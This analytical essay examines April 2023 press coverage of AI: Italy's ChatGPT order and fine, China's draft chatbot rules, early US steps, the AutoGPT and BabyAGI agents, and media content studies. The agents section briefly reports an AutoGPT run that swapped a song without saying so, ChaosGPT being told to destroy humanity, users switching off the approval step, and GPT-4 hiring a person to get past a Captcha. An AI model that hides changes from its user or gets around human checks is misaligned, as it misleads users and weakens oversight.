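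Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish such conduct, because the Irish authority's powers come from the Irish base and the conduct ended before that base existed. A foreign company could therefore launch across Europe, wait for national authorities to investigate, and set up a subsidiary before they reached a decision. The judge, however, reasoned that jurisdiction should not depend on first classifying each violation as finished or continuing, which is often uncertain. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment.

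The ruling does not affect the March 2023 order, which the Garante issued when OpenAI had no recognised base in the European Union. The order achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with producing the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age check within weeks, whereas no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. At the start of 2025 the Garante used the same kind of order against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026).

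### What China's draft required

China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, wrote new rules instead of applying a general privacy law. Its draft of 11 April had 21 articles and was open for comment until 10 May. The Times reported on the draft on 24 April in Chang Che's *China Says Chatbots Must Toe the Party Line* (2023). The table compares the Times article with companies' main duties under the draft, as translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

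| Article | What companies would have to do | In the Times report? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep output in line with "Socialist Core Values" and free of anything that subverts state power or harms national unity | Yes, in the headline and third paragraph |
| 4 | Make output "true and accurate" | Yes |
| 4, 12 | Prevent discrimination by race, belief, sex, age and other traits | No |
| 5 | Take responsibility for everything their systems generate, including through other companies' apps | No |
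| 6 | Submit a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch | Registration only |
| 7 | Use lawful training data that infringes no intellectual property, obtain consent or follow other legal procedures for personal data, and ensure accuracy and diversity | Privacy and intellectual property only |
| 9 | Make users give their real identity | No |
| 15 | Retrain a model within three months so that it does not repeat forbidden output | No |

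Where existing laws set no penalty, the Chinese regulator could fine a company up to 100,000 yuan, then about €13,000. That is tiny compared with the Italian maximum, but the regulator could also suspend or close the service, a far more serious threat to a company with a popular chatbot.

### Was the censorship emphasis fair?

Che described the draft as a move to "rein in" chatbots and put the Communist Party's censorship rules ahead of the rest. Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium China compared the regulators' method to Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" because, without an opposition to argue with, they could issue rules quickly and revise them later. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Che that generative AI created a conflict between two of the party's main goals, controlling information and leading in AI.

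The main example was ChatYuan, an app the engineer Xu Liang released in early February. Xu said people downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first hour. News reports then noted that it gave a bleak view of the Chinese economy and called Russia's war in Ukraine a "war of aggression". The authorities shut it down within days. Xu told Che that he was filtering sensitive keywords, hiring reviewers and training a second model to detect "incorrect viewpoints", but the app was still offline in late April.

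ChatYuan's closure is strong evidence that a Chinese company could lose its product over political content. It is weaker evidence about the draft rules, because the authorities closed ChatYuan two months before the draft existed and so evidently did not need new rules to censor a chatbot.

Among the specialists in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Seaton Huang wrote that the political requirements continued existing policy, and Rogier Creemers that they echoed a decade of earlier internet rules. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, saw the training-data requirements in Article 7 as new, and thought they would most likely leave Chinese companies struggling to assemble datasets as large as their competitors'. She also noted that Article 5 would make a developer liable for problems caused by another company's app. Caroline Meinhardt saw the draft as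 a sign that China would crack down on the collection of personal data for training.

Paul Triolo's comments are closer to the Times's emphasis. He argued that China's censors had long relied on blocking keywords, which would not work when a model composed a new answer to each question. Companies would have to train the model itself to conform politically, and he doubted that the regulator had the expertise to supervise them. In his view, a longstanding political demand had become technically difficult to meet. Che did report this difficulty and experts' disagreement about whether companies could overcome it.

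The emphasis was therefore defensible, though the headline featured the least novel part of the draft. Che mentioned privacy only in the second half of the article and omitted discrimination. Sheehan's comments show how much the choice of material shapes an account of the rules. In the Times he explained the party's political dilemma. For DigiChina he wrote mainly about regulatory technique, and praised Chinese officials for reusing tools such as the algorithm register from one set of rules to the next.

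The Italian and Chinese regulators both wanted a legal basis for using personal data in training and a way for people to get their data corrected or deleted. The Times presented the Italian demands as privacy protection and mentioned the Chinese ones briefly, under a headline about the party line. It had good reason to treat the two countries differently, since the Garante had no political restrictions on content to enforce and a court could overrule it. Even so, a reader of both articles would have had trouble noticing that the demands overlapped.

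### The final rules and the China objection

Che reported that analysts expected the regulators to soften the draft, and the regulators did. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures exempted research and products that companies do not offer to the public in China. They required companies to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of output and training data, rather than guarantee it as the draft had demanded. The agencies kept the requirement on socialist core values but dropped the three-month deadline for retraining, the rule on users' real identities and the specific fine. They also limited security assessments and registration to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

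Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among those who objected to the pause letter by saying that a pause would only benefit China. On the day China's draft rules appeared, Meyer (2023) replied in Fortune, in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, that China was now limiting itself. He expected the rules to hold back companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime, which Western sanctions were already keeping from the most powerful hardware, and concluded that the threat from China was not "such a solid argument" against a pause.

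Meyer was right that China was not racing ahead without restraint, but the pause would have restricted training, while the Chinese draft mostly restricted what companies could offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could have kept training a larger model while it waited for permission to release it. The exception was Article 7, which would also have slowed training if Toner's prediction was correct. The agencies then weakened that article and exempted research, so Meyer's argument was stronger in April than in July.

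The rules also did not keep Chinese companies out of the competition for long. People downloaded DeepSeek millions of times within a few days before the Garante restricted it in early 2025. Its success shows that a company under political controls can build a competitive chatbot. It does not show how much ground China would have gained during a six-month American pause in 2023, which would have depended on how far behind its companies were and whether they had the chips to catch up.

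### Washington's first steps

The United States had done much less. On 4 April a reporter asked President Joe Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he said it "remains to be seen" but could be. He added that technology companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe before releasing them. On 11 April, the same day as the Chinese draft, a Commerce Department agency asked the public how the government might use audits and certification to hold AI developers to account. Two weeks later the Federal Trade Commission and three other federal bodies announced that existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection applied to automated systems too, but none of these actions placed a new duty on any company.

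On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission to block new commercial versions of ChatGPT. The Times mentioned the request in its report on Italy. The commission opened an investigation into OpenAI that summer but did not stop its releases. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were all American companies, so the US government was much better placed than Italy's or China's to impose the moratorium that the pause letter had proposed as a fallback.

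## AI agents, and what the coverage stressed or left out

The pause letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models. On 30 March 2023, the day after the letter's release, Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, put AutoGPT online, a free program that got new abilities out of a model people could already use. It let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps without a new human instruction at each one, which made it an AI agent. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted a simpler program of the same kind. A friend named it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at almost any task. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, told Fortune's readers that BabyAGI was not AGI.

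### How the programs worked

GPT-4 only produces text, and AutoGPT is a program that turns that text into actions. The user types a goal, and AutoGPT prompts GPT-4 to break it into a list of tasks. AutoGPT then carries out one task with a tool, such as one that searches the web or writes files. It saves the result in a database, because GPT-4 keeps no memory between requests, and prompts GPT-4 to revise the list based on the result. The cycle repeats until GPT-4's output indicates that the goal has been reached or the user stops the program. Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI did not act on its own answers, but other developers soon built versions that could.

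For New Atlas' *The insane promise*, a reviewer asked AutoGPT, about a month after its release, to find easy campfire songs and make song sheets. It chose five songs, looked up lyrics and chords, and saved three songs in one text file and the other two in separate files. It also swapped one song for another without reporting the change. The job was more or less done, but the program started again and took at least ten more steps, browsing music websites without adding anything. The reviewer stopped it after 94 requests to GPT-4.

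One likely reason is that the program relied on GPT-4 to judge whether the job was finished. Whenever GPT-4 judged that the list could be better, the program searched again, found nothing useful and repeated the check. A fixed rule, such as stopping after five song sheets, would have ended this task, but many goals have no such clear end point. The reviewer's other attempts went worse. A program meant to find technology stories got stuck repeating Google searches almost immediately, and another, meant to manage a social media account, had produced only a bland strategy document after 20 steps.

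Users also paid again for every step that AutoGPT repeated. OpenAI charged three cents per 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) for prompts and six cents per 1,000 for answers, so a plan with 50 large steps could cost $14.40, or about 29 cents a step. The song requests were small and cost about 45 cents in total. When the reviewer gave the same goals to ChatGPT with web access, it returned a list of songs and links almost at once. The reviewer took this as a sign that AutoGPT was wasteful, but none of ChatGPT's links worked, and AutoGPT had at least produced song sheets.

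By default, AutoGPT showed the user its reasoning and next action, then waited for approval. Users could switch this off, and some wanted to see what it would do without close supervision. The stunt that drew the most press attention was ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to "destroy humanity." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the most harmful thing it did was tweet about an old Soviet nuclear weapon. The newsletter expressed more concern about a later agent with real abilities, because it would take only one person to give it such a goal.

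Agents fit poorly into a story about companies putting a race ahead of safety. No large company had hurried AutoGPT to market to beat a rival, and no internal reviewer had tried to block it. Nakajima was new to GitHub, the site where he shared his code, and was surprised when other people began to run it. A six-month pause would not have stopped either program, since both used a model that OpenAI had already released. Both illustrate AI Snake Oil's argument that new abilities now came mainly from connecting models to tools. OpenAI still had some control, because the programs sent their requests through its paid service and it could have refused them. But Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that future agents might run on free models as capable as GPT-4. OpenAI would not be able to block those agents.

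### What the Times published on agents

*Hard Fork* turned to agents on 14 April. The episode was mainly about the leak of classified American documents on Discord, a chat platform, and then covered the latest trouble at Twitter. Its last segment was billed as explaining "How A.I. is bringing us closer to 'Westworld'", a television series about a theme park full of lifelike robots. The reading list in The New York Times' *Inside the Hunt for the Discord Leaker, and Twitter Chaos Updates* (2023) has one item on agents, a study in which Stanford researchers used them to simulate human behaviour. Three days earlier another podcast, This Week in Startups, had also compared the study to Westworld in an episode title, *Stanford & Google's Westworld-like AI experiment, BloombergGPT, SF CRE collapse* (2023). The *Hard Fork* segment was therefore almost certainly about the Stanford study. The hosts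 may have mentioned AutoGPT in passing, but they did not link to anything about it.

The researchers, from Stanford and Google, had built a virtual world and filled it with characters controlled by a language model. They gave each character an identity, an occupation and relationships, and the characters chose what to do each day. When one held a Valentine's Day party, news of it spread and some of the guests arranged dates. Another ran for mayor, and the neighbours discussed the campaign over breakfast. The study showed that agents could behave in lifelike and unplanned ways, but their mistakes had no effect outside the simulation. AutoGPT was much clumsier, but it could already run code and spend its user's money.

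A podcast segment is weak evidence of how the paper as a whole covered agents, and the news pages may also have covered AutoGPT that month. They had covered a related subject on 29 March, when Metz and Schmidt reported the test in which GPT-4 could hire a person to get past a Captcha. That was an early example of a model using an outside service to reach a goal, but the reporters presented it as a fact about GPT-4 rather than as a new kind of software.

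Fortune's report of 15 April shows what a news article on agents could cover at the time. Kahn explained who had made the programs, how they worked and what risks they posed. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill, but told Kahn it was easy to imagine situations in which agents "would be difficult to control". Kahn added that criminals could use agents for cyberattacks and fraud, and that a careless user's agent might make unwanted purchases. He also reported that free programs threatened start-ups such as Adept AI, which had raised $415 million to build commercial assistants.

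Kahn was less careful about what the programs could do. He wrote that BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers. His evidence for such uses was mostly videos that users had posted, and people tend to post the attempts that work. The New Atlas reviewer tried something similar with AutoGPT and got only the strategy document.

The Times published a full feature on agents on 16 October, *How 'A.I. Agents' That Roam the Internet Could One Day Replace Workers* (Metz and Weise, 2023). It described how researchers at the chip company Nvidia had used GPT-4 to build an agent that played the video game Minecraft. Metz and Weise reported that the same approach could lead to assistants that use spreadsheets, calendars and travel sites, but that agents still got stuck in endless loops. They also covered the danger of letting a more skilled agent loose on the internet. The risk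 to jobs was prominent in the feature, whereas Kahn had concentrated on misuse and control. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expected agents to be a huge commercial opportunity with large consequences for society.

In April 2023 AutoGPT could not finish a songbook, and anyone who dismissed it for that reason was right about the program but underestimated how much agents would improve. By late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could work in large teams.

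### The rest of the month on Hard Fork

Klein's column and the investigation of Google and Microsoft both presented safety as in conflict with a race, but this framing was likely because both were about companies under competitive pressure. *Hard Fork* is a better test because its hosts choose a new subject every week. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Hard Fork* lists five episodes between 31 March and 28 April. These are only a sample of the Times's output, and their descriptions show how the show advertised each subject rather than everything the hosts discussed.

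The 31 March episode, an interview with Sundar Pichai, fits the frame exactly. According to the description, Google could "scramble to catch up" or move slowly because the technology might be harmful. Klein's 7 April appearance fits less well. Its description mentions business models and what government could do, but gives a different reason for haste: many researchers find the prospect of discovery "too sweet to ignore" whatever the risks. A law that removed the commercial pressure would leave that curiosity in place.

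The other three episodes fit poorly or not at all. The "Westworld" segment was about lifelike behaviour. On 21 April the show ran Klein's conversation with the historian Chris Miller about computer chips. Chips are essential to AI and to the rivalry between the United States and China, but the description mentions neither. On 28 April the hosts discussed a song with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and the Weeknd, which went viral before streaming services took it down. They asked whether removing such songs was right, or whether singers could profit from synthetic copies of their voices, as Grimes had suggested. Those questions concern who owns a voice and have little to do with whether a company released a model too early.

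The show described AI as a race more often before the pause letter. Episode descriptions from 3 February, 10 February and 17 March all refer to an "A.I. arms race", but none of the four from April does. This is probably because the big launches came in February and March, and April had none of that size. The emphasis of the April news articles also varied with their subjects. Grant's report on Samsung was almost entirely about competition, while the reports from Italy and China were about privacy and censorship.

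### What the content analyses measured

Content analyses, which sort articles by fixed rules and count the results, can test impressions like these on a much larger scale. Four recent ones cover periods that include April 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after it. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the tone of coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the kinds of risk that journalists reported in six countries, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) looked for the main debates about AI. None gives its main results for the Times alone or for April alone.

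| Study | Articles | Period | From the Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | June 2022 to May 2023 | None |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 | January 2018 to November 2023 | 128 |
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 | January 2022 to October 2024 | 366 |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 | January 2018 to June 2024 | Included |

Ryazanov and colleagues studied 18 of the most visited English-language news sites but left out the Times because of its paywall. On those sites, the number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT to 842 a month after it, a little more than a sixfold increase, although the researchers call it tenfold in their abstract. They used a language-analysis program to label the type of situation described in each sentence about AI, such as a warning. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%,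 and warnings became three times as common relative to other labels.

Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. These percentages cover only sentences that already mentioned danger. The researchers concluded that coverage had become "much more alarmist", which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. The later period included the pause letter, and a reporter who accurately describes a public warning adds to the count of warnings without endorsing the warning.

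This corpus does not include the Times, but one of the researchers' example sentences, from another outlet, repeats a Times report that Pichai had issued a "code red" over the threat from ChatGPT to Google's search business. The newspaper's account of the race could therefore reach people who never paid to read it. Ryazanov and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 3,098 AI articles from four news outlets, more than 200 of which were written by Cade Metz. Metz also helped to write the first report on the pause letter and the October feature on agents. A newspaper's framing of AI may therefore partly be the work of one reporter.

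Xian and colleagues found calmer coverage. A computer model classified 66% of their articles as neutral in tone and 28% as positive, leaving about 6% negative. However, about an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, and companies rarely use those to criticise their own products. The model's developers had trained it on tweets, and in their tests it classified only about 74% of tweets correctly. Articles on regulation and security were less positive than those on business, and national American outlets were less positive than local and specialised ones. The weekly figures also support the idea that framing follows events. Articles on companies' technology peaked in February, around the launches of Bard and the new Bing, and articles on regulation and security peaked in early May, after the White House met technology executives.

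The best-known study of the Times alone, a 2017 paper by Fast and Horvitz, examined 30 years of its AI coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, according to Xian and colleagues. Hopes for health care and education had grown in the later years, but so had worries about ethics, jobs and the loss of control. Another study, of the Times, the Guardian and two technology outlets, found that the tone had become more critical over time. The findings are compatible, since coverage can become more critical and still be positive on balance. Neither study can show how the Times covered chatbots in April 2023. But given the trend toward criticism, a cautious article that month would have departed less from past coverage than the optimistic average suggests.

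### Competition, extinction and present harms

Allaham and colleagues had a language model summarise the negative effects of AI reported in each article and sort them into seven categories. Its results agreed well with those of human coders on a sample of 300. Among the American articles, 37.4% reported social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% reported deliberate misuse, and 20.1% reported failures and limits of the AI systems themselves. An article could count in several categories.

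These results can't show how common the race frame was. The category for social and economic harm covers the danger that competition will push companies to release unsafe systems, along with lost jobs, inequality and pollution. A story about Google hurrying Bard to market would therefore be counted the same way as one about data centres' electricity use. The researchers also started with articles that reported harm, so they might have missed stories that treated the race purely as a business contest, as much of Grant's Samsung article did.

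Anthis and colleagues came closer to the question by combining newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets with 57 interviews, conducted in 2021 and 2023, with people working in AI. They used a computer to group words that appear in similar contexts into topics, which guided the interviews. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up was central to one of the three main debates they identified. The other two were about how developers should build AI and whether it is a tool or something more like a mind. This suggests that the Times had picked up a disagreement that mattered well beyond its own pages. It doesn't show that the Times gave the disagreement the right amount of space, and the interviewees were people who attended online AI events, not a cross-section of the public or even of the industry.

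The same studies indicate that distant risks did not push present ones out of the news, though critics had charged that the pause letter fed hype and drew attention away from present harms. Ryazanov and colleagues did find some support for the critics. Unspecified threats roughly doubled as a share of the danger-related sentences they read, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But sentences about specific dangers, such as fraud and abuse with AI tools, also became more common, and the researchers thought these did more to explain the overall shift. In the American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, loss of control shared a category with ordinary technical failures, and even together they were less common than economic harm or misuse.

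Stories about extinction could still have pushed present harms out of readers' minds. Counting articles can't settle this, because a single frightening story may make more of an impression than ten about biased mortgage software. To test this, researchers would have to give some readers a story about extinction, others a story about a present harm and the rest neither, then ask them all how much they worry about discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. If the critics are right, readers of the extinction story should worry less about these things than readers who saw neither story.
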